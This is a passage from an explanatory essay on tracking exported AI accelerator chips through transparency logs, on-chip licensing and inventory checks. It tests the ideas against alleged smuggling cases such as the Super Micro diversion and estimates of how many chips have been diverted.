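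Drivers, the software through which an operating system uses a chip, give the vendor more leverage. If the vendor checks only the customer's account before a download, a registered customer can pass the file to an unregistered one. Under a stricter scheme, the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, would reject a new driver unless it came with a signed permission for that chip. In both cases the old driver would still work, so a holder denied new drivers would feel the effect gradually, as new models and tools came to need them.

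Activation is closer to what browsers do. The chip would leave the factory locked, and its firmware would unlock it only after receiving a signed message containing the chip's number and an inclusion proof for the transfer. A working chip would therefore require a log entry, much as a Merkle Tree Certificate does. But a chip can't detect a later sale. In the running example, all 8,000 chips would activate in Malaysia after three correctly logged handovers, and the 80 that the buyer later sold in secret would already be unlocked. One-time activation therefore secures only the early transfers, which are already easier to log.

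Time-limited licences extend the check over the chip's whole life. In one version, offline licensing, a regulator signs a licence for one chip and a fixed period or amount of computing. The operator loads it as a file, so the chip needs no internet connection. The chip checks that the signature is valid and that the licence is unused and carries the chip's own number. It runs until the allowance is gone, then stops or slows to a small fraction of its normal speed. An allowance measured in computations is safer than one measured in days, because an owner might interfere with the chip's clock.

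Some existing accelerators could probably support this after a firmware update. They would have to reject firmware that the maker hasn't signed, block downgrades to older versions that lack the check, and record used licences in protected memory. Nvidia's H100 appears to have the necessary features. An owner with the right equipment could still attack the chip physically.

Ansari compares three hardware designs that would count computations. One spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each of which can disable the circuits around it. At fewer than 40,000 transistors per block, they would use at most 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Another puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. This is easier to protect, but nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down. RAND, a research institute,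 has suggested the third design, which is cheaper. The H100 already counts its own operations, and extra logic could stop the count at a maximum set by a licence. Ansari considers this design the weakest against a determined adversary, because engineers built the counters for debugging and firmware can access them.

Ansari classes on-chip metering as "requires R&D", a category for plausible ideas without working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If development began in January 2027, the chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. Chips without the mechanism would keep working in the meantime, and smugglers would presumably pay more for them.

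Even a perfect licence check would not reveal a secret sale. The Malaysian buyer could keep requesting licences for the ten servers and email them to the new owner. If licences lasted three months, the buyer would have to sign 320 false requests a year for the 80 chips, and it would have to stay in business to do so. That would hinder smugglers who use short-lived front companies, and a thief would get no licences. To stop a buyer who keeps filing false requests, the regulator would need evidence of who holds a chip, or where it is, before renewing its licence. A region lock has a similar weakness, because a country code stored in firmware doesn't change when the chip crosses a border. The lock works only if the chip can establish its location.

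### Outages and lawful resale

A chip that needs permission to run can stop for reasons unrelated to smuggling. Browser checks have already failed this way. In *CT Log List (assetVersion) Failing to Update*, a developer reports that some iPhones with an outdated list of logs blocked ordinary websites, including the video site Bilibili. A data centre would lose far more from a similar failure, which could interrupt a training run that had already taken weeks.

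Offline licences reduce the risk from outages because operators can renew them early. If each licence lasts 90 days and lawful operators renew with 30 days left, the licensing service could fail for up to 30 days without stopping any of them. A server stolen at a random moment would run for another 30 to 90 days, or 60 on average. Longer licences give operators more protection from outages but also let stolen servers run for longer.

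A broken or stolen signing key would be harder to fix. In the design with 10,000 blocks, the chip stores the keys for checking licences in memory that nobody can change after manufacture. The design also uses ECDSA, a signature scheme that a large quantum computer could break. Zorz reports that Cloudflare expects such computers within years, and an accelerator made today might still be running when they arrive. A chip design would need a way to replace its keys as safely as browser makers can replace theirs with a software update.

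A website that loses its certificate can get another at little cost, but a used server resold without a valid licence may be worth only its parts. The last registered owner might be bankrupt or ignore the buyer's emails. Apple's Activation Lock, which ties an iPhone to its owner's account, deters thieves but also leaves refurbishers with working phones they cannot sell.

The registry could accept a court order or a liquidator's signature in place of the missing owner's, and it could set a deadline for deciding on transfers. Lawful buyers could also check whether a used server was stolen before paying for it. The burden would still fall mostly on small resellers, who have fewer staff to handle the paperwork than Nvidia or a large cloud company. Exempting old, slow chips would spare many of these resellers.

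### Sovereignty and the kill-switch dispute

A foreign government may object even if the system never fails. Malaysian hospitals and banks could come to depend on servers that run only while the US government keeps renewing their licences, and a future administration might withhold renewals in a trade dispute. Buyers worried about this could turn to Chinese accelerators, which would reduce American sales and leave more chips outside the log.

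Shared control might answer part of this objection. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) proposes firmware that enforces rules agreed in a multilateral process. In a simple version, a licence could need signatures from any two of three bodies: the US Commerce Department, the Malaysian trade ministry and an international registrar. Washington could not shut down a data centre alone, because the other two bodies could renew the centre's licences, and Malaysia could not keep diverted chips running alone. But Washington might not accept a system in which others can overrule it. Licensing could also be limited to fewer buyers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) presents offline licensing as an option for dealing with less trusted actors, or for a future in which the risks of AI development justify it.

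The dispute over kill switches is about the same power to stop a chip, and about the fear that criminals or spies might seize it. Nvidia says, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Critics of chip security rules also cite the Clipper Chip, a US encryption device of the 1990s with built-in access for law enforcement, which the government abandoned after a backlash. Defenders of offline licensing can reply that it doesn't need a remote off command. An intruder who took over the licensing service could not stop any chip that already had a valid licence. This protects against sudden sabotage, but a regulator could still achieve the same result as a kill switch by refusing to renew licences and waiting for the current ones to run out.

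The Chip Security Act is a US bill that would make companies verify the location of exported accelerators. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill, quotes a clause saying that the bill may not be read as requiring "chip security mechanisms that may hinder the capability or functionality" of a product, such as kill switches and geofencing. The Action Fund calls this an explicit ban, but the quoted wording would still let a vendor add a kill switch voluntarily. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reads the draft as prohibiting features that disable a chip without due process. It adds that the draft postpones decisions on slowing chips down until after a feasibility study.

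The Action Fund reassures buyers that a chip with location-checking software would keep working normally after being moved. That addresses the fear of a kill switch, but it also means the software would not pressure chip owners to log transfers the way browsers pressure websites to log certificates. The ten servers would run abroad as well as they did in Malaysia, and the regulator would have to discover the sale from location reports or other evidence.

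## Who vouches that an entry is true

Pressure on chip owners could at best get every transfer reported, and the reports might still be false. When the distributor reports delivering 1,000 servers to the Malaysian buyer, the log's operator can verify the distributor's signature. But nobody from the operator's office saw the crates, so the operator depends on other people or their instruments to learn what the crates held and where they went.

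A record system cannot check facts about the outside world, so it depends on whoever or whatever reports them. Engineers call this the oracle problem. The name comes from work on blockchains, where an oracle is any person, sensor or service that supplies a ledger with outside facts. A bitcoin exists only in its ledger, so recording a payment and making it are the same act, and the computers that keep the ledger can check that the payer owned the coin. *Formalizing Oracle Trust Models for Blockchain-Based Business Applications* (Caldarelli, 2022) traces attempts to extend this to physical goods back to the "colored coins" of 2012, which attached commodities to bitcoins. Developers hoped to trace goods as reliably as coins, but goods can change hands without any change to the ledger. Somebody therefore has to report each movement, and the ledger's usual checks don't cover the report.

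*Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019) gives the example of a customer who pays for an item in cryptocurrency. The ledger proves the payment but doesn't show whether the seller shipped the item. The *Overview* notes that this problem affects digital systems in general, so a Merkle log run by a government registrar has it too. Faster searches don't solve it. According to Supply Chain Dive, a trade publication, a blockchain cut the time Walmart needed to trace a package of sliced mangoes to its farm from nearly seven days to a few seconds. Walmart still relied on its suppliers to have recorded the right farm.

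### What a signature proves

A signature on an entry proves who made the statement, but the statement may still be false. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), a recent internet standard for supply-chain logs, acknowledges this limit. It describes a design called SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust. An issuer, such as a manufacturer or an auditor, signs a statement about an item. The log's operator checks the signature and the issuer's identity, applies any further rules it has published, adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a receipt. SCITT was designed with software in mind, but the standard's definition of an item includes physical goods, and it mentions hardware supply chains as a possible use.

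The IETF standard warns that issuers can make false statements, on purpose or by accident, and that "registering a Statement only proves it was produced by an Issuer". Issuers can also withhold statements, so the standard advises readers to refuse any statement that lacks a receipt, much as browsers refuse certificates that lack similar proof. However, an accelerator runs just as well without a receipt. Several issuers may also sign conflicting statements about the same item, and each reader then decides whom to believe.

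A log's operator could catch some false entries by comparing each new entry with earlier ones. It could refuse an entry if the sender isn't the chip's registered holder, which would stop a reseller from recording the sale of one chip to two customers. It could also refuse an entry that has a chip leaving a warehouse before it arrived. A careful liar would still pass these checks by keeping false entries consistent with earlier ones.

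### Mistakes, lies and agreed lies

An entry can be false because somebody made an honest mistake, one party lied, or all the parties agreed on a lie. An obvious safeguard is two-sided reporting, in which the seller and the buyer both sign. *Secure Blockchain-Based Supply Chain Management with Verifiable Digital Twins* (Botta, Fusco and colleagues, 2021) describes a food-tracing system that uses it. The sender's entry marks the item as in transit and names the intended receiver. The receiver then either accepts the item and becomes its registered owner, or rejects it, which leaves it registered to the sender.

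| Problem | Example at the final handover | Effect of requiring both signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | The distributor's clerk lists the wrong serial numbers | The buyer may notice and reject the entry |
| Lie by one party | The distributor reports 1,000 servers but delivers 990 | The buyer refuses to sign for the missing ten |
| Lie agreed by both | Both report delivery in Malaysia, but the crates went elsewhere | None: both sign |

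A second signature helps against mistakes only if the buyer checks the entries itself. Suppose the distributor's clerk gets 1% of the serial numbers wrong, so that 80 of the 8,000 entries for the final handover are false. If the buyer reads the numbers off the hardware and overlooks one error in twenty, four false entries remain. If the buyer's clerk copies the numbers from the delivery note, all 80 false entries remain with two signatures each.

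Two-sided reporting works best against a lie by one party, because in an ordinary sale the seller and the buyer have opposing interests. A buyer who has paid about $400,000 per server won't sign for ten servers that never came. Investigators can then check the transfer that lacks a signature, though the missing signature doesn't show who is lying, since the buyer might have received the servers and denied it.

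Some lies are hard for the other party to notice. Botta and colleagues give the example of a farm that runs short of buffalo milk and mixes cow's milk into its mozzarella. The farm's recorded output stays plausible, and a shop can't easily detect the cow's milk. A buyer of accelerators can check more easily, by running the server and measuring its speed.

In a diversion, the buyer often wants the false entry as much as the seller does. A distributor could even set up a front company and sign for both sides. Botta and colleagues assume a trusted registration authority that checks every participant's credentials and gives each only one identity. For a chip log, that authority would have to detect shell companies in every country where dealers sell accelerators. The log could also require signatures from the carrier and the customs broker, so that more people would have to take part in the deception,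 but this helps only if the smugglers don't choose the carrier and the broker themselves.

### How often honest records are wrong

Retailers have good reason to keep accurate stock records, since they use them to decide what to reorder. Yet DeHoratius and Raman (2008), in *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, examined nearly 370,000 records from 37 stores of one retailer and found that 65% were wrong. Differences between stores accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in errors, so a few badly run stores were not the cause. Differences between product categories accounted for 26.4%, and the remaining 71% or so was among records within the same store and category. Stores that audited their stock had fewer errors.

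A later study of about a million product lines at seven European retailers found errors in around 60% of the stock records, according to RGIS, which sells stock counts and so benefits from such findings. Records that overstated the stock did so by 6.6 units on average.

A chip log should be much more accurate than a shop's stock record. A shop typically records a count, such as 40 tubes of toothpaste, and one stolen or misplaced tube makes it wrong. A chip log has a separate entry for each serial number, and people handle a $400,000 server more carefully than a tube of toothpaste.

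Even a low error rate would help smugglers hide diversions, though. An investigator who sees only the mismatches can't tell the clerk's 80 honest errors in the example from the diversion of ten servers holding 80 chips. In a registry of ten million chips, an honest error rate of 1% would produce 100,000 false entries. A regulator that wants to treat mismatches as signs of diversion would first have to reduce clerical errors.

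### Moving the trust to someone else

Sensors could replace some human reports. *Trust but verify* (2021) argues that people are prone to collusion, bribery, error and fraud, and proposes making sensors the only oracle. The regulator would then have to trust whoever makes, installs and maintains the sensors. In a chip shipment that could well be the distributor or the buyer.

Australian beef exporters have tried combining sensors with a blockchain on shipments to China. *Garbage In Garbage Out* (Powell, Foth and colleagues, 2021) reports from one such project that a blockchain doesn't fix unreliable sensor data, and that the stored data "may simply be immutable garbage". The researchers give up on absolute truth and rely on "common knowledge", roughly the facts that all the parties accept and know the others accept. They would also design incentives for good conduct along the supply chain.

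Several of the same researchers tried having more than one party sign the records. Cao, Foth and colleagues (2022) followed 92 cattle and their meat from the farm to food service and registered about 6,000 data points, or roughly 65 per animal. The trial showed that a working supply chain can produce detailed, jointly signed records, but it's unclear from the number of data points how many were true. A related paper by Cao, Powell and colleagues, *Strengthening consumer trust in beef supply chain traceability*, tested a prototype with Chinese consumers. Such a test can show what makes people believe a record, which matters much more to a beef exporter than to an export-control officer. Agreement among the parties is weaker evidence for chips than for beef, because smugglers can agree on a false destination.

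A separate trial on the same trade route gave every pack, carton and pallet its own code. Veen (2021), writing for the system's supplier in *Evidence-based digital traceability trials for beef exports to China*, reports that the system traced 480 retail packs by air from Brisbane to Beijing. A later shipment went by sea with a tracker among the cartons. The tracker recorded the temperature throughout, but it could fix its position only within reach of a mobile network, so it recorded no positions between Brisbane and Shanghai. Staff filled the gap by looking up the ship on a public website, which was good enough for frozen beef. A chip smuggler, however, could take the tracker out of the crate and leave it in the Malaysian warehouse, where it would keep reporting its own position correctly.

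Another remedy is an independent attester, someone outside the sale who confirms what happened. Caldarelli describes an experimental project at a dairy cooperative in northern Italy, whose managers wanted to help customers recognise counterfeits. The dairy records only products whose origin an outside authority has certified, and an IT consultant uploads the data. The authority could conspire with the dairy to certify false data, but Caldarelli thinks this unlikely, because the authority has no partnership with the dairy and would lose the trust of other producers. However, the authority doesn't handle the upload, so the dairy or the consultant could still upload something other than what the authority certified.

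A chip log could close this gap by having an inspector sign the entry. The inspector would have to be chosen and paid by someone other than the seller or the buyer. The inspector would also have to be present at the handover, because one who comes a year later can see where a server is but not how it got there.

Relying on penalties for false reports means trusting investigators to catch them, since a fine doesn't deter anyone who expects to escape it. If a lie earns a gain G and investigators catch it with probability p, the penalty must exceed G/p to make lying unprofitable. For example, if diverting ten servers earns an extra $2 million and investigators catch one such lie in twenty, the penalty must exceed $40 million. Nvidia or a large distributor could pay that and would also lose its reputation, but a front company might have nothing to seize. Supply Chain Dive suggests denying system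 access to anyone caught entering false data, but that would hardly deter a company that exists for a single deal.

Botta and colleagues would instead test the goods. Their "verifiable digital twin" is a record that people can compare with the physical item. A scanner is trained on samples to recognize the biochemical fingerprint of a category of food, and can then distinguish, for example, buffalo mozzarella from cow's-milk mozzarella. The log stores the result and the scanner's number.

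The protocol's security proof shows that an attacker can do no more harm to it than to an ideal version run by a trusted party. The proof assumes that the scanner's maker is honest, that an honest supervisor oversees the training and that nobody can tamper with a scanner undetected. If those assumptions hold, a farm can't pass off the cow's milk mozzarella it submits for testing as buffalo mozzarella. But the scanner can't tell apart two items of the same category. A scanner that recognised Nvidia's H100 would accept any H100, so the Malaysian buyer could keep one genuine chip and scan it again under the serial number of every chip it had sold.

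### When the log follows the label

The scanner trick works because the number in the log is only weakly tied to one physical chip. Hashes solve this problem well for software. A SCITT statement about a program can include the program's hash, and anyone with a copy can hash it and compare. Physical goods can't be hashed, so they carry labels instead, and Caldarelli warns that people can tamper with QR codes, electronic tags and holograms.

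The Italian dairy considered printing its code on the rind, but cutting the cheese would have damaged the code, so the dairy put it on the package. A counterfeiter can copy a genuine code onto a fake package, and a customer who scans it will get confirmation that the cheese is authentic. Fresh cheese has a short shelf life, so an old code leads to an expired product, which reveals the fake. But an accelerator can stay useful for years, so an old serial number wouldn't look suspicious.

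A copied label may still be detected if people scan both objects, because the log will then show one chip in two locations. Moving a label creates no such contradiction. Suppose the Malaysian buyer peels the labels off ten servers, ships the servers abroad and sticks the labels on ten cheap machines. An inspector who scans every label in the data centre will honestly report that all 1,000 registered servers are there. The report is wrong about the ten shipped servers because the log has, in effect, tracked their labels instead of their chips.

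Packaging makes a scanned label even weaker evidence of which chips are present. Veen describes a "Russian doll" method, in which a worker scans the largest container and the system automatically transfers the records of everything inside. If a pallet holds ten servers with eight accelerators each, one scan could generate entries for 80 accelerators that the worker never saw. Large shipments probably need a shortcut like this, but every entry then relies on the assumption that nobody has opened the boxes since their contents were last checked.

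A feature of the object itself is harder to move to another object than a label is. CSIRO's *Supply Chain Integrity* programme in Australia uses isotopic and biogeochemical signatures to trace farm products to a region, and sometimes to a single property, and genomic signatures to identify the individual animal. A chip log likewise needs to identify individual chips, because a licence covers particular chips and a buyer may own thousands of the same model. According to Supply Chain Dive, makers of manufactured parts can stamp a cryptographic key into each one and register that key on a blockchain. But if the key is visible, a counterfeiter can copy it as easily as a QR code. A secret key inside the chip would be much harder to copy, and an inspector could test for it without relying on the label.

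## How diverted accelerators produced false and missing records

US prosecutors allege that in December 2025 smugglers put serial-number stickers on dummy servers to deceive a government inspector. They say the real servers, built around Nvidia accelerators by the California manufacturer Super Micro Computer, had already gone to China without a licence. Prosecutors in other cases describe front companies, a made-up brand and shipping papers that looked valid. By their account, the records in these cases were false or incomplete from the start, so nobody needed to alter them later.

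### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three men: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who managed its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The indictment, summarised in the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, alleges that Liaw and Chang had executives of a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", order servers as if for the firm's own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and sent them through its facilities in Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.

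Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and prosecutors say at least $510 million of them went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. At roughly $400,000 per server, the price implied by the Malaysian seizure of October 2026, $2.5 billion would buy 6,250 servers holding 50,000 accelerators. The actual number depends on the mix of models, which included Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200.

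According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's orders grew. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, which made it look as though Company-1 had enough data centre space for everything it was buying.

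EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports from court records that the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025. Prosecutors say the inspectors saw non-working replicas and that the real servers were already in China. If each server had held eight accelerators, the audit record would have falsely accounted for 16,856 chips.

The Commerce Department planned its own check that December, called a post-shipment verification. Officials visit a buyer to see whether exported goods are where they should be. On 18 December, the day before the visit, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker in a warehouse that Company-1 had rented. They unpacked replicas, used a hair dryer to loosen and reattach labels and serial-number stickers, and put the replicas back into Super Micro's boxes. Sun then allegedly answered the officials'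 questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. The Justice Department calls this an attempt to pass the inspection and does not say that it worked.

### What one defendant admitted and another denies

According to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts of conspiracy: to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. His plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027. The plea establishes that Sun joined those conspiracies. It doesn't prove the case against anyone else, and details such as the false leases and the hair dryer come from the indictment.

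Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty. In July 2026, Börse Express' *Super Micro Computer Aktie* (2026) gave his trial date as 2 November, but on 8 December the Justice Department described him as still awaiting trial. EconoTimes reports that he is due in court on 3 May 2027.

The Justice Department's December announcement, *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), added a defendant, the Chinese businessman Shuwei "Sam" Shao. Prosecutors allege that Shao used his companies as a front for server orders that were really for customers in China and for Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Shao and Chang are fugitives. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed or Super Micro. Megaspeed said in November that its business was lawful, according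 to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Super Micro blames "three rogue individuals" and says it stopped doing business with Megaspeed in February 2025.

### The same case with a perfect log

Suppose the prosecutors' account is true, and Super Micro and Company-1 had been reporting transfers to a chip log with valid Merkle proofs and many independent witnesses. The log would have contained an entry for each server's delivery to Company-1. Because those deliveries happened, the entries would have been correct about the chip, the parties and the place, and false only about the declared use. But the log would have been incomplete, because it would have had no entry for the next transfer, from Company-1 to a customer in China, which was the one that broke the law. The registry would have kept listing about 50,000 chips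 as Company-1's.

If the log had also accepted audit results, the August count, instead of correcting the error, would have added 2,107 signed confirmations that the servers were in Southeast Asia, each with a valid inclusion proof. The weak point was the binding between stickers and servers. The stickers identified servers that had left, and an auditor can check a sticker on a machine that doesn't work, whereas challenging a secret key inside a chip requires a working machine. An official who compared the registry with the audit would have found that they matched perfectly and might have trusted both more.

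The log would still have been useful once investigators had another lead. As in the Malaysian example, they could have used the serial number of a server found abroad to look up the buyer's signature and the hashes of its paperwork, including the leases. Proof that a server reached China in May 2025 would also have shown that the August confirmation was false, and the log would have identified who signed it. An investigator who learned that one of Shao's companies was a front could have looked up every other server it had bought.

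The prosecutors' public evidence of the concealment comes from camera footage and encrypted messages, neither of which would have appeared in a transfer log. They allege that the defendants used the messages to discuss how many servers to order and where in China to send them.

### Front buyers in Thailand and Florida

Smugglers who use a front company may fail before any chip moves. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes an October 2023 order, placed in the name of a Thai company, for 750 servers at about $170 million. Six hundred of the servers contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. Tommy Shad English, an American who claimed to act for the Thai company, signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going to China. He then paid more than $20 million towards the order.

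The scheme began to fail when English asked the seller to include his two alleged partners in an email discussion of the compliance review. The seller replied that one partner's company was in China, and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was included. The chip's manufacturer then could not verify the Thai end user, and the sale did not go ahead. In April 2024 English allegedly tried again with a different Thai company and an order for 500 servers, but that attempt also failed. The charges against all three men are unproven.

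Because no servers changed hands, a transfer log with perfect completeness, accuracy and integrity would have had no entries for these orders, even though somebody tried to buy 1,250 servers under false names. The signed certificates would have been the most useful record. If the log had included them, any manufacturer could have seen that the same man had signed for two Thai companies within seven months. This is a good reason to log attempted purchases as well as completed ones, though honest buyers might object to competitors learning about orders that fell through.

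In a case in Tampa, Florida, an alleged front company called Janford Realtor bought graphics processors bound for China. Prosecutors say it had never completed a property deal. A log would have recorded the sale to Janford accurately but missed the later transfer. Someone reading the log might have questioned why an estate agency was buying AI chips, but the smugglers could have avoided this by choosing a more plausible name.

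### A false brand in Houston and a divided consignment in Taiwan

Prosecutors in Houston allege that workers at a US warehouse stripped the markings from Nvidia accelerators and relabeled them SANDKYAN, a brand that doesn't exist. A chip log would still have listed the accelerators under their real serial numbers with the last holder to report them, while the export papers described SANDKYAN products. No entry in the log would have matched those papers, as with the Malaysian servers that smugglers declared as electric components.

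The missing entry is again a failure of completeness, but removing the markings also makes it harder for a customs officer who opens the box to find the chip's history. If a serial number survived somewhere on the hardware, the officer could still use the log to find the last known holder. Without one, the officer might have thousands of logged chips to consider.

Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people on 24 August 2026. They allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips entered China. If a log had correctly recorded the delivery of all 130 to a declared owner, 57% of the registry's locations for that consignment would later have been wrong. The other 56 servers may have been where their entries placed them. An owner in that position can show a visitor real, working machines with matching serial numbers and say that the rest are in another building. This would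 be cheaper than making replicas, but it works only if the visitor doesn't insist on seeing every server.

### A true financial record that does not locate the chips

Nvidia's accounts show that a correct record can reveal little about where chips are. In fiscal 2025, which ended in January 2025, Nvidia booked $23.7 billion of revenue, or 18% of its total, from customers billed in Singapore, but shipments to Singapore accounted for less than 2% of revenue. Caro's *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) takes both figures from Nvidia's annual filing, where the company explained that customers used Singapore to centralise invoicing and that the products were "almost always shipped elsewhere".

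These percentages imply total revenue of about $132 billion, so shipments to Singapore were worth less than about $2.6 billion. Products worth at least $21 billion that were billed there must have gone to other countries. A company may lawfully pay in one country for equipment it uses in another, so this isn't evidence of smuggling. But the billing figures don't show whether a product was lawfully delivered to a data centre in Japan, for example, or ended up in China.

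A chip log that counted each invoice as a transfer would have the same problem. Even if the log were complete, accurate and unaltered, an inspector who followed it could end up at an accounts office in Singapore rather than where the chips were delivered. The log would need a separate entry for the physical delivery, with an address and the name of the company that took possession. Nvidia now reports revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters instead of by invoice location. That shows more about who is buying, but Nvidia's latest annual report says the end customer and the shipping location "may be different" from the headquarters location.

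### What the chip maker knows

According to prosecutors in the Super Micro case, $510 million worth of servers went to China in late April and mid-May 2025. That May, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He pointed out that one of the company's large systems weighs nearly two tonnes, too much to carry off in a backpack. The weight wouldn't have been much of an obstacle to the alleged scheme, which used a commercial logistics company.

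Huang gave a different answer to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang now believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He described the supply chain as "complicated and vast", with leaks along the way. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. He added that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he had come to recognise that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Five days later, prosecutors announced the indictment that mentions Megaspeed.

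Huang's statements about Nvidia's customers could be true even if large numbers of its chips reached China. Nvidia can know to whom it sold a chip without knowing who bought it three sales later. Its signature in a chip log would therefore be strong evidence of the first sale but no evidence of later ones. Nvidia might also not much want to find out more. Caro argues that its business never depended on knowing where the chips went, and a supplier that investigates its buyers may lose some of them. Huang told the senators that Nvidia had since created the post of chief compliance officer and deployed a system called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling.

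### Comparing the records

The table is based on the assumptions that prosecutors are right about each case and that the parties would have entered the same information in the log as in their other paperwork. It includes a Los Angeles case in which the shipping labels listed Malaysia or Singapore as the destination of goods that prosecutors say were bound for China.

| Case | What a perfect Merkle log would have contained | What failed | What investigators could still have used |
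|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | True deliveries to Company-1 with a false declared use; no shipments to China; possibly 2,107 false audit results | Completeness; accuracy of the declared use; binding during the audit | Signatures for every server, the false leases' hashes and the names of those who confirmed the count |
| Thai front companies | Nothing, because neither order was completed | None of the three properties | The buyer's certificates, if the log accepted them |
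| Janford Realtor | A true sale to Janford | Completeness | The name of an unlikely owner |
| Los Angeles | Deliveries to Malaysia or Singapore | Completeness if the goods stopped there; accuracy as well if they didn't | The exporter's signed statement of the destination |
| Houston relabelling | The last reported sale under the real serial numbers | Completeness; binding once the markings were gone | The last known holder, if a serial number survived |
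| Taiwan | Delivery of all 130 servers to the declared owner | Completeness, for 74 servers | The owner's signature for each missing server |
| Nvidia's Singapore billing | True sales to customers billed in Singapore | None, but the entries gave the place of billing | The customers' names, as a starting point for finding the deliveries |

No row shows an integrity failure. The smugglers had no reason to tamper with existing records, because they could enter false information or leave transfers out.

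### What the five-country licence rule changes

In the Los Angeles case, the export papers looked valid when the goods left the United States, partly because exports to Malaysia and Singapore did not need a licence at the time. Smugglers could name either country as the destination and avoid applying for one. The Commerce Department closed this route with a rule it issued on 16 November 2026 (The Straits Times, *US to curb China's access to AI chips*, 2026). Exports to both countries, and to Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, now need a licence unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

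A licence requirement creates another record before the chips move. An exporter has to name the end user to officials, who can investigate that company first. In the Thai case, the manufacturer's failed attempt to verify the buyer seems to have stopped the sale, and Commerce could now make a similar check on every non-exempt order for Thailand. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also covers transfers within each of the five countries. A Malaysian company may therefore need a licence to sell its servers to another Malaysian company, and officials could compare that licence with the entry in a chip log.

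The Super Micro allegations suggest how smugglers might respond to the new rule. Company-1 allegedly used false documents to pass itself off as the end user, and it could have attached the same documents to a licence application. The final shipment to China needed a licence long before November 2026, and the alleged conspirators didn't get one. So the rule improves the records of the first export but gives officials no new information about the final shipment. A front company might also claim to have a US parent, so that the exporter would file a report instead of waiting for a licence. Others could move to a country that doesn't require a licence.

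### How many accelerators smugglers have moved

Known cases give only a minimum count of diverted chips. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is as much computing power as one or two of the largest AI supercomputers had in early 2026. The alleged Super Micro scheme, at roughly 50,000 chips, would equal about a ninth of that estimate.

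Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Tavenner that indictments and investigative journalism have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, and that adding them up gives the minimum estimate. Epoch AI, a research group, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, have used these reports to build statistical models of the total. The models have to allow for undiscovered schemes, which Feldgoise regards as the main source of uncertainty.

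If investigators know of D smuggled chips and a share h of all smuggled chips remains hidden, the total is D / (1 − h). With D at 50,000, the total is 100,000 if half are hidden and 500,000 if nine-tenths are. Feldgoise mentions both shares as possibilities, and the known cases alone can't settle which is closer. The characteristics of those cases may not help either, since they are unlikely to be a random sample. A scheme that buys from an American manufacturer or uses a warehouse in Houston leaves more evidence within reach of US investigators than one that operates entirely abroad. Very large orders probably attract more attention too.

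New prosecutions don't necessarily make the total clearer. Constantin reports that around the start of October 2026, prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China. At $400,000 each, that would be 750 servers with 6,000 accelerators. If the charge is true and the chips were not in earlier counts, the minimum rises by 6,000. The estimated total might rise by much more if the modellers had underestimated smuggling, or not at all if their estimate already allowed for these undiscovered chips.

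Smugglers who escape prosecutors' attention would also leave their transfers out of a chip log, so the log would not directly reveal the hidden share. It would, however, show how many chips each company outside China is supposed to hold. Inspectors could then count the chips each company actually has, and any shortfall would have to come from diversion, theft, unreported scrapping or a mistake in the records.

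## Finding missing entries by counting chips and sampling them

To find unreported transfers, inspectors have to compare the log with something outside it. Counting the chips that factories make can reveal chips that never entered the log, and counting the chips in a data centre can reveal chips that left without an entry. If a full check would take too long, inspectors can check a random sample.

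### Balancing factory output against the log

If a log covers every accelerator made after a certain date, its total should satisfy a simple balance:

output − scrap − known stock = chips in the log

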